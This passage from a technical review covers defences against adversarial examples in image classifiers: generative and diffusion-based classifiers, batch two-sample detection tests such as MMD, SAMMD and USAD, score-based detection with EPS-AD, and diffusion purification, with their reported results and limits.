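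They argue that this design has an advantage over PixelDefend because the classifier and detector use the same model. If the model were accurate, an image could pass as a dog only if it was close to real images of dogs, so the label would be correct unless the image was ambiguous. But Fetaya and colleagues' earlier example showed that even a nearly perfect model may not be accurate enough.

### Analysis by synthesis on MNIST

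Schott and colleagues trained a separate VAE on each of the ten MNIST digits, a method they call analysis by synthesis (ABS). For each class, ABS searches for the input z whose decoded image G_y(z) best explains x, by maximising

−‖G_y(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − (a penalty for unusual z)

where σ sets how much a mismatch counts. The maximum approximates a lower bound on log p(x|y). The search resembles Defense-GAN's, but ABS runs it once per class and uses the results to choose the label. It tries 8,000 random inputs per class and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. Schott and colleagues avoided using the VAE's encoder at this stage because an attacker could fool it.

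ABS adds a small constant to each class's likelihood before computing probabilities, rather than rejecting images outright. If every likelihood is much smaller than the constant, the classes become almost equally probable. In the cat and dog example, a constant of e⁻¹³⁰ would leave image A at 99.995% "cat" but move image B to 50%.

The table gives the median size of the smallest successful change, then accuracy when changes were limited to the size in the heading. Binary ABS first rounds each pixel to black or white. All four classifiers were about 99% accurate on clean digits.

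| Classifier | L2, limit 1.5 | L∞, limit 0.3 | L0, limit 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 1.1; 8% | 0.08; 0% | 9; 19% |
| Adversarial training | 1.4; 35% | 0.34; 88% | 4; 0% |
| ABS | 2.3; 80% | 0.23; 8% | 22; 78% |
| Binary ABS | 1.3; 39% | 0.44; 77% | 36; 82% |

Adversarial training protected well only against L∞ attacks, the kind used in training. ABS did much better against attacks in the other two norms but kept only 8% accuracy under L∞ attacks. The rounding in Binary ABS fixed this weakness but removed much of the protection against L2 attacks. Rounding alone explains much of the L∞ result, since an ordinary network trained on rounded digits kept 64% accuracy against L∞ attacks.

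Schott and colleagues also derived a minimum L2 distance that an attacker must move each image to fool the model, which averaged 0.69 for ABS. The derivation assumes that the search finds the best z. Many of the images that fooled ABS looked to people like something between two digits, so some of its errors were on ambiguous images.

The evaluation included an attack designed for ABS, but exact gradients were not available, so the other gradient attacks used estimates. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this may have given ABS an unfair advantage. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, ABS labelled only 54% of clean images correctly.

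### The difficulty with photographs

Li and colleagues call their generative classifiers deep Bayes. These classifiers use one VAE-like model for all classes and need only ten samples of z per class. They also did poorly on clean CIFAR-10 images, with two of the models below 50% accuracy. Li and colleagues therefore tested mainly on two CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes and frogs, where accuracy was above 90%.

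Under PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13 of the 255 steps in pixel intensity, four versions still correctly classified 67% to 84% of the images they had classified correctly before the attack. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the figure was only 2% to 30%. Attacks that did not use the model's exact gradients were less successful, which suggests that the robustness did not come from hidden gradients.

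Detection was less successful on photographs. With thresholds that flagged 5% of clean training images, the likelihood tests caught MNIST attacks with budgets of 0.3 or more. They failed on airplanes and frogs at a budget of 0.1, even though that change is visible. An attack on the classifier and detector together was detected less often but also fooled the classifier less often. On all ten classes, Li and colleagues modelled the features of an ordinary classifier instead of pixels, which kept clean accuracy at about 90% and improved both robustness and detection.

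Fetaya and colleagues explain why class has so little effect on a photograph's likelihood. With ten classes, the correct class receives 99.999% of the probability if its log-likelihood is only about 14 nats higher than that of each other class. On CIFAR-10, 14 nats is less than 0.01 bits per dimension, while the likelihoods of clean images can differ by more than 1 bit per dimension. A picture of a cat therefore has almost the same likelihood under the class "dog" as under "cat", so a likelihood threshold cannot detect that the class is wrong.

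This also makes generative classifiers hard to train. Describing an image takes over 10,000 bits, and knowing its label saves at most 3.3 of them, so a model can ignore the label and still reach nearly the same likelihood. A flow trained for likelihood alone classified 56.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Changes to its training or design raised its accuracy to at most 84.0%, with slightly worse likelihoods.

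Fetaya and colleagues then attacked two such flows with the Carlini-Wagner attack and the boundary attack, which uses only the system's decisions. The adaptive boundary attack starts from a real image of another class and moves towards the target image while keeping the wrong label and passing the detector. The table gives the share of attacks that fooled the classifier and went undetected, with an L2 limit of 1.5 on MNIST and 0.13 on CIFAR-10.

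| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, static | 0–1% | 0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, adaptive | 14–17% | 3–6% |
| Boundary attack, static | 36–43% | 67–72% |
| Boundary attack, adaptive | 0% | 100% |

The CIFAR-10 detector failed completely against the adaptive boundary attack, even though its threshold was strict enough to reject 21.4% of clean test images. Testing it with only the Carlini-Wagner attack would have made it look robust.

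To find out why, Fetaya and colleagues gradually blended pairs of images from different classes. On MNIST, the likelihood dropped partway between the two images, and only 0.5% of the pairs produced blends that all passed the detector. On CIFAR-10, every blend passed, and the blends had a slightly higher likelihood on average than the real photographs. The models tend to assign higher likelihood to simple images, which may explain the CIFAR-10 result, since blending two photographs tends to reduce contrast and fine detail.

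They also replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with grey pieces of CIFAR-10 photographs. The model still labelled 98% of the digits correctly, but its likelihood no longer fell for images between classes. The failure on photographs therefore comes largely from the amount of detail unrelated to the class, rather than from difficulty telling the classes apart.

### Diffusion models as classifiers

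Diffusion models offer a more accurate way to compare classes. During training, random noise of varying strength is added to images, and a network learns to predict the noise. If the network also receives a class label, its prediction should be best when the label is right. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, use this to classify images with

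p(y|x) = exp(−loss_y) / Σ exp(−loss_c)

where loss_y is the weighted average squared error in predicting the noise when the network receives label y. This follows from Bayes' rule if all classes are equally common, because −loss_y is, apart from a small constant, a lower bound on log p(x|y). With losses of 10 for "cat" and 12 for "dog", the probability of "cat" is 88%.

The formula uses the lower bound in place of the likelihood, which can cause errors. Chen and colleagues reduce these errors by first moving the image towards higher likelihood, as purification does. Their classifier kept 75.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under adaptive attacks with an L∞ budget of 8/255, 4.77 percentage points above the best adversarial training at the time. The most robust classifier in Bunzel's 2026 comparison had a similar accuracy of 75.3%, although the tests differed.

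The designers measured the 75.67% using their own attacks, so it is weaker evidence than an independent re-test. Early results for diffusion-based purification were too high. Chen and colleagues themselves reduced the accuracy of one such defence from 71.29% to 44.53%, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites 16.8% for purification when the evaluation controls for randomness.

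Diffusion classifiers also have some theoretical support. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) proves limits on how quickly their outputs can change as the image changes. It also combines these classifiers with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image, to guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the label.

More recent papers still describe diffusion classifiers as robust, but these classifiers have not replaced adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) cites earlier work on their robustness, but says that the competitive models on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, rely on adversarial training. It uses diffusion models only to help train ordinary classifiers, which avoids the computation needed to run diffusion models on every new image. *Diffusion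 Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains a classifier on a diffusion model's internal features and reports good robustness without adversarial training.

Chen and colleagues' formula gives every image a label, however unusual the image is. Adding the same amount to every class's loss leaves the probabilities unchanged, so image B would again pass as a cat. To reject it, a detector would need a threshold on the losses themselves.

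## Is an attack easier to detect in a batch of images than in one?

Most of the detectors described so far judge each image separately. A system that receives many images can instead test whether a batch comes from the same distribution as clean images. This can be much easier, because small differences add up across the batch.

Suppose a detection score has a standard deviation of 1, and an attack raises its mean by 0.5. A threshold that flags 5% of clean images then flags only about 13% of adversarial ones. But the mean score of 50 images has a standard deviation of only 0.14, so a test of that mean with the same false positive rate flags 97% of batches of 50 adversarial images. If only 10 of the 50 images are adversarial, the mean rises by 0.1 and the test flags 17% of batches.

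A two-sample test applies this idea without a score designed in advance. It compares a batch of incoming images, or queries, with a reference set of clean images. Its power is the share of attacked batches it flags.

### Maximum mean discrepancy and the permutation test

The usual measure of how far apart two sets are is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two images are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/b²), is the same bell curve that kernel density estimation uses, with bandwidth b. It equals 1 for identical images. Then

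MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

where x and x′ are independent clean images, and y and y′ are independent queries. To estimate it, the test averages the kernel over all pairs of different images within each set and over all pairs with one image from each. If both sets come from the same distribution, images are as similar across the sets as within them, and the estimate is close to 0. With a Gaussian kernel, the exact value is 0 only if the two distributions are identical.

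For example, the sets {−1, 1} and {−3, 3}, with both values in each set equally likely, have the same mean, 0, but variances of 1 and 9. Comparing means therefore can't distinguish them. With b = 2, MMD² is 0.684 + 0.500 − 2 × 0.193 = 0.798, which clearly separates the sets. With b = 20, the kernel value is close to 1 for every pair of numbers, and MMD² drops to 0.001. At that bandwidth, comparing {−1, 1} with {1, 3}, which has the same variance but a different mean, gives 0.020. A very wide kernel therefore detects little except differences in the mean.

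An estimate from a small batch is rarely exactly 0 even when every image is clean. A permutation test determines how large it has to be:

1. Compute the MMD between the reference set and the queries.
2. Pool all the images, shuffle them, divide them into two sets of the original sizes and compute the MMD again.
3. Repeat the shuffling R times, and count the shuffled values that are at least as large as the original one. Call this count c.
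4. Flag the batch if (c + 1)/(R + 1) is at or below the chosen false positive rate.

With 100 shuffles and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test flags a batch if at most four shuffled values are at least as large as the original value. The justification is the same as for PixelDefend's single-image p-value, except that this test ranks the original division among the shuffled ones. Like PixelDefend's, the test controls only false alarms, and it does so for any measure of difference and any batch size.

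### The first test and its failure

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues ran this kind of test on raw inputs with a Gaussian kernel. They argued that adversarial images must have a different distribution from the training images, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly.

This argument is stronger for batches than for single images. In the concentric spheres example, an adversarial point can look just like an ordinary one, but a batch made up entirely of errors is very unlikely to be a random sample from a distribution on which the classifier almost never errs. However, an operator doesn't know the true labels and so can't count the errors, which means the test has to rely on some other difference.

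The table gives their MNIST results. The middle column is the average MMD from the original images, in sets of 1,000. The last column is the smallest batch size they tried at which all 200 repetitions of the test flagged the attack.

| Change to the images | MMD | Batch size needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.105 | – |
| Attack on a decision tree, about one pixel | 0.100 | over 500 |
| JSMA, a few pixels | 0.14 | 100 |
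| Attack on a linear classifier | 0.524 | 10 |
| FGSM, budget 0.275 | 0.603 | 50 |
| Mirroring | 0.306 | not tested |
| Blurring | 1.021 | not tested |

Blurring produced a larger MMD than any of the attacks, so a large value does not necessarily indicate an attack. Grosse and colleagues also tested each class separately, which cut the batch size needed to detect JSMA to 50, but only when they grouped images by their true class, which an operator would not know.

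Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with their own attack, without trying to evade detection. The test correctly accepted clean batches, but it also accepted batches of 100 adversarial MNIST images. On CIFAR-10 it missed the attack even with 10,000 images, the entire test set. This is probably because the attack changes images so little. It moves a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of only about 0.2, so the distance between two altered images typically changes by no more than about 0.4, which barely affects the value of a kernel based on pixel distances.

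### A kernel based on the classifier's features

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, also found that the original test failed on CIFAR-10, using six attacks. They blamed the way it used MMD and made three changes:

- They compared images by the classifier's features as well as by pixels. Their kernel is k(x, y) = [(1 − w) · s(x, y) + w] · q(x, y), where s is a Gaussian kernel on the features just before the final layer, q is a Gaussian kernel on the pixels, and w is a number between 0 and 1.
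- They tuned w and both bandwidths to maximise MMD² divided by the standard deviation of its estimate, which approximately maximises the test's power.
- They replaced shuffling with the wild bootstrap, which multiplies the terms of the estimate by correlated random numbers. Shuffling assumes that the images are independent, but an attacker may make several adversarial images from one original. Clean queries can also depend on each other, as successive frames from one camera do, and this can cause false alarms.

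The resulting test, SAMMD, had the highest power against every attack among the tests they compared, with 500 images per set and a budget of 8/255. It flagged 5.3% of clean batches of house numbers and 4.9% of those from a small version of ImageNet, close to the intended 5%. The researchers also tried MMD on features based on local intrinsic dimensionality and the Mahalanobis distance, but dropped both versions because they flagged far more than 5% of clean batches.

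SAMMD needs more queries than those in the batch it tests. Gao and colleagues tuned its kernel on 500 clean and 500 adversarial images before testing it on other batches, so an operator would have to collect many queries from an attack to tune the test in the same way.

They argued that this tuning also protects against adaptive attacks, because the attacker can't know the final kernel. They therefore aimed their adaptive attack at a version with fixed settings, and designed it to fool the classifier and lower the detection statistic at the same time. Only 61% of its images fooled the classifier, compared with 100% for the ordinary attack, and the test still detected them. But an attacker who knows the tuning procedure could imitate it on their own images, so the unknown kernel may offer less protection than this suggests.

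### Denoising what the test flags

Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD*, give a theoretical reason why it should be hard to fool the classifier and a batch test together. For two classes, and attacks that leave the true label unchanged, they prove that

error rate on adversarial images ≤ error rate on clean images + d₁

where d₁ is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the clean and adversarial distributions assign to any set of images. If a classifier mislabels 5% of clean images and an attacker wants it to mislabel 95% of adversarial ones, d₁ must be at least 0.9. An attacker who makes the two distributions nearly identical has to give up most of those errors.

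The proof doesn't guarantee detection, because no practical test measures d₁. The detector in DDAD (later renamed DAD) instead measures MMD with one tuned kernel. An attacker may be able to lower this MMD while d₁ stays large.

DDAD also tries to avoid discarding the clean images in a flagged batch. It first tunes a kernel like SAMMD's on clean and adversarial images. It then adds random noise to adversarial images and trains a second network, the denoiser, to clean them. The training reduces the classifier's error on the denoised images and the MMD between those images and real clean ones. In use, images that the detector accepts go straight to the classifier, and those it flags go through the denoiser first. Adaptive PixelDefend follows a similar rule for single images, but DDAD needs adversarial images for training.

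The researchers report higher accuracy than earlier defences on both clean and adversarial images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including under adaptive attacks. A false alarm also does less harm than it would if the system rejected the whole batch, although denoising may still cause errors on clean images.

### USAD's two measures

A test that needs hundreds of images is slow to detect an attack. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAMMD's power fell from 91% for batches of 100 adversarial images to 78% for 50 and 59% for 20. These figures are approximate, since two other experiments in the paper, both using PGD with a budget of 4/255, measured its power for batches of 50 at 83% and 56%.

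Zhou and colleagues noticed that the features of adversarial batches were much more spread out than those of clean batches, yet the MMD values of the two overlapped. Their test, USAD, therefore measures spread directly. For a set of images, let

V = average k(x, x) − average k(x, x′)

where k is a Gaussian kernel on the classifier's features and x and x′ are different images. Since k(x, x) is always 1, V is 1 minus the average similarity within the set. The variance discrepancy is the squared difference between V for the reference set and V for the queries.

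For {−1, 1} and {−3, 3} with b = 2, V is 0.316 and 0.500, so the variance discrepancy is about 0.034. Comparing ordinary means would miss this difference, but MMD with the same kernel detects it, with a value of 0.798. When Zhou and colleagues describe MMD as a comparison of means, they are referring to means in a space defined by the kernel, which can reflect the whole distribution. They claim that variance discrepancy has the advantage of needing only a small batch to estimate, because spread is a single number. However, it misses the difference between {−1, 1} and {1, 3}, for which it is 0.

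USAD also measures how images respond to added noise, an idea Roth and colleagues had used on single images. For each image, USAD makes 200 copies, adds faint random noise with a standard deviation of one pixel step, and computes a covariance matrix showing how the features vary together across the copies. It then computes the MMD between the matrices of the reference images and those of the queries. Zhou and colleagues expected adversarial images to respond differently because many lie near a decision boundary or depend on brittle features.

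USAD combines the measures by putting them in a vector t and computing tᵀΣ⁻¹t, where Σ is their covariance matrix when both sets are clean. This gives less weight to measures that fluctuate a lot on clean data. A permutation test sets the threshold, so USAD needs no adversarial images for training.

The table shows test power on CIFAR-10 when every query is adversarial and the L∞ budget is 4/255. MMD-DUAL is an MMD test that combines several kernels. Each adaptive attack targets the measure named in its row.

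| Test | Attack | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | PGD | 29% | 49% | 83% |
| MMD-DUAL | PGD | 75% | 98% | 100% |
| Noise response alone | PGD | 49% | 83% | 100% |
| Spread alone | PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD | PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise response alone | Adaptive | 39% | 71% | 91% |
| Spread alone | Adaptive | 19% | 33% | 61% |
| USAD | Adaptive | 82% | 99.8% | 100% |

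With ten images, USAD and spread alone both had a power of essentially 1 against ordinary PGD, so the noise measure added nothing. The noise measure did help in other settings. For FGSM images made to fool a vision transformer on ImageNet, spread alone caught 53% to 81% of batches of 50, depending on the budget, while the noise measure caught them all.

USAD also did better when the attack targeted a different network from the one supplying the features. With features from a ResNet-18, SAMMD's power against AutoAttack fell from 99.5% to between 37% and 40% when the attack targeted other networks, while USAD's stayed at 100%. Very small changes were still hard to detect. For batches of 50 FGSM images made to fool a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, USAD's power was 97% at a budget of 4/255 but only 31% at 2/255.

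The adaptive results are promising, especially because the attacker had full access to the classifier and the detector, but the attacks were fairly weak. Zhou and colleagues ran their iterative attacks for only five steps, while Gao and colleagues used 20. The adaptive attack also subtracted the detection statistic from the classifier's error without adjusting their relative weights. Carlini and Wagner had shown that a poorly scaled objective can make a detector look more robust than it is. A longer attack with better weights might therefore lower USAD's power further.

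### Mixing adversarial images with clean ones

An attacker can also hide adversarial images among clean ones. Zhou and colleagues tested this with batches of 50 images and the same PGD attack. The table gives the share of batches flagged.

| Adversarial images in the batch | SAMMD | Noise response alone | Spread alone | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40 | 62% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
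| 30 | 34% | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 20% | 14% | 100% | 90% |
| 10 | 5% | 7% | 78% | 35% |
| 0 | 4% | 6% | 6% | 4% |

USAD flagged every batch of ten adversarial images, but only 35% of batches that mixed ten adversarial images with 40 clean ones. An attacker can therefore avoid detection more easily by adding clean queries, without changing the adversarial images. Spread alone flagged 78% of the mixed batches, so combining it with the noise measure made detection worse here. The noise measure was of little use at this proportion of adversarial images and apparently weakened the combined result.

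A larger batch makes an attack easier to detect only if it brings in more adversarial images. Collecting more queries strengthens the evidence if the adversarial share stays at 20%, but once an attacker has sent ten images and stopped, further clean queries only dilute them.

### Limits of testing in batches

A flagged batch does not show which images are adversarial. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge this and intend their trained single-image detector to identify those images. Zhou and colleagues suggest ranking the images by how much each contributes to USAD's result, but their limit on false alarms applies only to the batch as a whole. An operator could also slow down the sender's requests, have a person review the batch or run a detector that needs more computation on it.

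As with PixelDefend's p-value, harmless changes such as a new camera can trigger the test, because it responds to any difference in distribution that its measure can detect. Zhou and colleagues report that USAD's two measures had clearly different values for adversarial batches than for batches with one harmless shift. An operator could use such a difference to investigate an alarm, but the permutation test may flag both kinds of batch because it compares queries only with the clean reference set.

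False alarms also accumulate. A service that receives a million clean images a day and tests them in batches of 50 runs 20,000 tests a day. At a false positive rate of 5%, about 1,000 of these tests raise a false alarm. Lowering the rate to 0.1% would cut this to about 20, but each test would need at least 999 shuffles and would be less likely to detect an attack.

The most serious limit is that an attacker may need only one successful query, for example to get a single forbidden picture past a filter. One adversarial image in a batch of 50 is only 2% of the batch, and USAD already missed most batches when 20% of the images were adversarial. Even if the test flags the batch, the classifier may already have returned its answer for that image, unless the operator withholds every answer until the batch is complete.

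Batch tests are better suited to checking a dataset before anyone uses it. Gao and colleagues describe a company that hires several people to label images. Some of them may secretly add adversarial images to spoil the training data, which is poisoning rather than evasion. The company could test each person's images as a batch and reject them all if the batch differs from trusted clean data, without having to identify the altered ones.

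## What do diffusion models add?

Diffusion models provide another quantity to measure for detectors that must judge each image as it arrives, without waiting for a batch. These models generate images by removing noise step by step, using an estimate of the score, the gradient of the log-density with respect to the image. The score contains one number for each pixel value, the rate at which the log-density rises as that value increases. Together these numbers give the direction in which the image becomes more probable fastest. This score is different from a detection score, although a detector can compute one from it.

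### How a network learns the score

Any positive density has the form

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

where E(x) is a number that a network can compute from the image, and Z is the constant that makes the density add up to 1. Computing E for one image is quick, but computing Z means adding up exp(−E) over every possible image. Taking logarithms gives log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z. Since Z is the same for all images, changing a pixel does not affect it, and it drops out of the gradient. A network can therefore learn the score without anyone computing Z.

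Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, describe the usual training method, denoising score matching. It adds random noise with standard deviation σ to a clean image x, which gives a noisy image x̃, and trains the network s to minimise the average of

‖x̃ + σ² · s(x̃) − x‖²

The training loss is small when x̃ + σ² · s(x̃) is close to the clean image, so learning the score amounts to learning to remove noise. Suppose σ is 0.1, a noisy pixel value is 0.60, and the best estimate of the clean value is 0.55. The score for that pixel is (0.55 − 0.60)/0.1² = −5, which is negative because lowering the value would make the image more probable.

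Strictly, the network learns the score of noisy images. When the noise is faint, this is almost the same as the score of clean images, but the network trains only on points close to clean images and may be unreliable elsewhere. Stronger noise covers more of pixel space but blurs the details of the distribution. A diffusion model therefore uses one network trained on many noise levels, often 1,000, with the noise level given as an input.

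### When a small score is misleading

For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, log p(x) is a constant minus (x − μ)²/(2σ²), so the score is

−(x − μ)/σ²

For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the score is −1 at x = 1 and −3 at x = 3. Its size is proportional to the distance from the mean, so flagging points where the score is large in size is the same as flagging points where the density is low.

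This no longer holds when the density has two peaks. Suppose half the data come from a bell curve centered at −3 and half from one centered at 3, both with standard deviation 1.

| x | Density | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.199 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.121 | −1 |
| 5 | 0.027 | −2 |
| 0 | 0.004 | 0 |

At x = 0 the effects of the two peaks cancel, so the score is zero even though the density is only about 1/45 of its value at a peak. A detector that flags large scores would flag x = 5 before x = 0, although the density at x = 0 is one sixth of the density at x = 5. Images of different kinds presumably have gaps like this between them, and the classifier's decision boundaries may run through those gaps.

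The score can also be small where the density is too high to be typical. In the earlier example of 3,072 independent bell curves, the score is zero at the centre but has a length of about 55 at a typical sample.

Even so, the size of the score reveals many static attacks. Yoon and colleagues measured its L2 norm and found that adversarial images usually had larger norms than clean ones. The exceptions came from attacks designed with the defence in mind. One of these follows the classifier's gradient and the score in equal parts, so it makes the image more probable while trying to change its label. Against Yoon and colleagues' purification defence, this attack left 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.0% for a similar attack that ignored the score, so keeping the norm down apparently weakened the attack only slightly.

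### EPS-AD: averaging over noise levels

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, found that the norms of clean and adversarial ImageNet pictures overlapped heavily at every noise level. Their detector, EPS-AD, uses more of the information in the score:

1. Make noisy copies of the image, one at each of the first T noise levels. T is 20 for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet, out of 1,000.
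2. Estimate the score of each copy with a ready-made diffusion model.
3. Average these scores. The result, called the expected perturbation score, still has one number for each pixel value.
4. Compare this average with the averages for a set of clean images, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) from the batch tests.

In the last step, the "batch" is a single image y. If S is the averaged score and k is a Gaussian kernel, the detection score is

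MMD² = average k(S(x), S(x′)) − 2 · average k(S(x), S(y)) + 1

where x and x′ are clean images. The first term is the same for every y, so only the similarity between S(y) and the clean averages matters. If clean images have an average similarity of 0.7 to one another, a new clean image will get about 0.7 − 1.4 + 1 = 0.3. An image with an average similarity of 0.4 will get 0.9. Unlike a norm, this comparison also takes the direction of the score into account.

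Averaging over noisy copies of one image helps for the same reason as averaging over different images in a batch test. The random noise partly cancels, while the effect of the perturbation remains.

Averaging also makes the choice of noise level matter less. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for detecting an L2 version of FGSM on CIFAR-10. The second column uses the score at one level, without adding noise to the image, and the other two average over all levels up to the one shown.

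| Noise level | Norm at this level | Norm of the average | EPS-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.989 | 0.802 | 0.699 |
| 10 | 0.986 | 0.953 | 0.957 |
| 20 | 0.977 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| 50 | 0.759 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| 200 | 0.560 | 0.981 | 0.994 |
| 1,000 | 0.514 | 0.967 | 0.987 |

From level 20 upwards, the choice of level barely affects the averages, while detection using the norm at a single level falls almost to chance. But averaging over only five levels does worse than using a single score.

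Zhang and colleagues also prove that if clean images follow a single bell curve, their averaged scores centre on zero, and adding a perturbation ε moves that centre away from zero by an amount proportional to ε. But the proof treats ε as fixed in advance, whereas an attacker chooses it after seeing the image and can choose one that makes the score smaller. On the single bell curve, for example, moving a point from 2 to 1.5 reduces the size of its score from 2 to 1.5. The proof also assumes a single peak, so it does not cover gaps between peaks. In the two-peaked example, averaging would not help at x = 0, because by symmetry the expected score there is zero at every noise level.

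### How well EPS-AD detects static attacks

The table gives the area under the ROC curve on ImageNet for a ResNet-50 classifier, first for a perturbation budget of 4/255 and then for 1/255. The Mahalanobis detector, which uses the classifier's features, was trained on the same attack used to test it.

| Attack | Mahalanobis | Norm at one level | Norm of the average | EPS-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
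| FGSM | 0.879; 0.769 | 0.983; 0.565 | 0.999; 0.694 | 1.000; 0.998 |
| PGD | 0.977; 0.812 | 0.897; 0.535 | 0.998; 0.615 | 1.000; 0.964 |
| BIM | 0.984; 0.830 | 0.721; 0.524 | 0.922; 0.562 | 1.000; 0.985 |
| BIM, L2 version | 0.983; 0.864 | 0.676; 0.520 | 0.717; 0.546 | 1.000; 0.993 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.961; 0.834 | 0.897; 0.535 | 0.998; 0.617 | 1.000; 0.955 |
| AutoAttack | 0.952; 0.873 | 0.915; 0.535 | 0.994; 0.611 | 1.000; 0.994 |

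CIFAR-10 was easier. With a budget of 4/255, EPS-AD had an area of at least 0.999 for every attack, but the norm at a single level already had an area of at least 0.967.

At 1/255 on ImageNet, both norms did little better than chance, while EPS-AD still separated the images well. Its advantage there comes largely from the kernel, which contains a neural network that Zhang and colleagues trained on 20,000 adversarial images as well as 10,000 clean ones. The adversarial images were made with two versions of FGSM at exactly this budget. The kernel also depends on the scores. When they applied it to raw pixels instead, the area was only about 0.71, even at larger budgets. With scores but no added noise, the area was between 0.926 and 0.996 at 1/255, and adding the noise raised it by only about 0.02 on average.

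Although EPS-AD was trained only on FGSM, it also worked on the other attacks in the table. It also worked when the classifier changed, since it doesn't use the classifier's features. When the attacks targeted a ResNet-101 instead of the ResNet-50 used in training, the Mahalanobis detector's area for PGD fell from 0.977 to 0.770, while EPS-AD's stayed at 1.000.

At a budget of 2/255, EPS-AD detected attacks on CIFAR-10 about as well with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet as with one trained on CIFAR-10. With the ImageNet model, its areas under the curve were between 0.966 and 0.999. This suggests that the detector responds mainly to fine texture that most photographs share, as PixelCNN's likelihood does. Zhang and colleagues report only areas under the curve, so it is unclear how many attacks EPS-AD would catch at a very low false positive rate.

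### An attacker who knows about EPS-AD

Zhang and colleagues tried one adaptive attack, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255. It used PGD to maximise the classifier's error minus α times the MMD. With α at 0, the attack fooled the classifier 96% of the time, and EPS-AD's area was 1.000. With α at 1, the area fell to 0.915, but the attack fooled the classifier only 4% of the time. They conclude that making an image resemble clean ones removes its ability to mislead the classifier.

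Another explanation is that α = 1 gives the MMD so much weight that the classifier has little effect on the search. A smaller α might evade the detector about as well and fool the classifier much more often. The area had already fallen to 0.930 at α = 0.0001, but they give no success rate for that setting. They modelled the experiment on Ma and colleagues' adaptive test of local intrinsic dimensionality, a test that had made that detector look far more robust than it was.

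In 2026 Zhou and colleagues, who designed the batch test USAD, wrote that EPS-AD is vulnerable to adaptive attacks that use diffusion models, citing two earlier papers. One of them, Feng Liu, is also an author of the EPS-AD paper. They did not attack EPS-AD or compare it directly with USAD, explaining that it judges images one at a time and doesn't explicitly control false alarms. The 2023 experiment comes closest to testing their claim, but it used ordinary PGD. An attack that searches among images a diffusion model could generate might do better, because the scores of those images should look ordinary.

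### Converting an image to noise and back

A diffusion model can also run in the other direction and turn an image into noise. With a method called DDIM, neither direction involves randomness, so an image leads to one noise pattern, and that pattern leads back to one image, though not exactly the original. Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2024), in *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds*, tested whether this round trip changes adversarial images in a recognisable way.

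The detector puts each image through the diffusion model's round trip and passes the result to an ordinary image classifier, which was trained on the results from 10,000 clean and 10,000 adversarial images. The diffusion model learns from clean images alone, but the classifier also needs examples of attacks.

On ImageNet, the detector caught 95.0% of PGD images with a budget of 1/255 and wrongly flagged 8.7% of clean ones. At 8/255, these rates were 99.7% and 0.2%. Carlini-Wagner images were harder to detect, with rates of 90.1% and 12.4%. The detector caught every image from DiffAttack, which alters the noise pattern inside a diffusion model and converts it back into a picture. However, the detector's round trip needs many steps. For PGD at 1/255, accuracy was 93.2% with 1,000 steps, 80.3% with 500 and only 53.0% with 250, which is close to guessing.

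Lorenz and colleagues take their results as strong evidence that adversarial images lie off the manifold that the diffusion model has learned. But a trained classifier can use any consistent difference between two sets of images, and theirs never measures distance from a manifold. It also did very badly on kinds of attack that it wasn't trained on, which would be surprising if all attacks left the manifold in a similar way. They acknowledge this weakness and say the method is not sufficient on its own, partly because of its limits in adaptive settings.

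### Purification with diffusion models

PixelDefend repairs an image by choosing more probable pixel values one at a time. DiffPure (Nie and colleagues, 2022) instead adds enough random noise to drown out the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model. Too much noise also destroys the picture's content. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a two-peaked density, where an image that starts at one peak can end up at the other. DiffPure uses the same noise level for every image, but *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds less noise to images for which EPS-AD's averaged score has a smaller norm. In one of the paper's examples, the classifier called a dog a frog after purification at noise level 100 but labelled it correctly at level 60. On CIFAR-10, the method raised DiffPure's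 accuracy on clean images from 89.7% to 93.3%, but accuracy under an adaptive attack hardly changed (48.0% to 48.6%). *NADD* instead adds more noise, then corrects the result to keep it close to the incoming image. It reports 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255.

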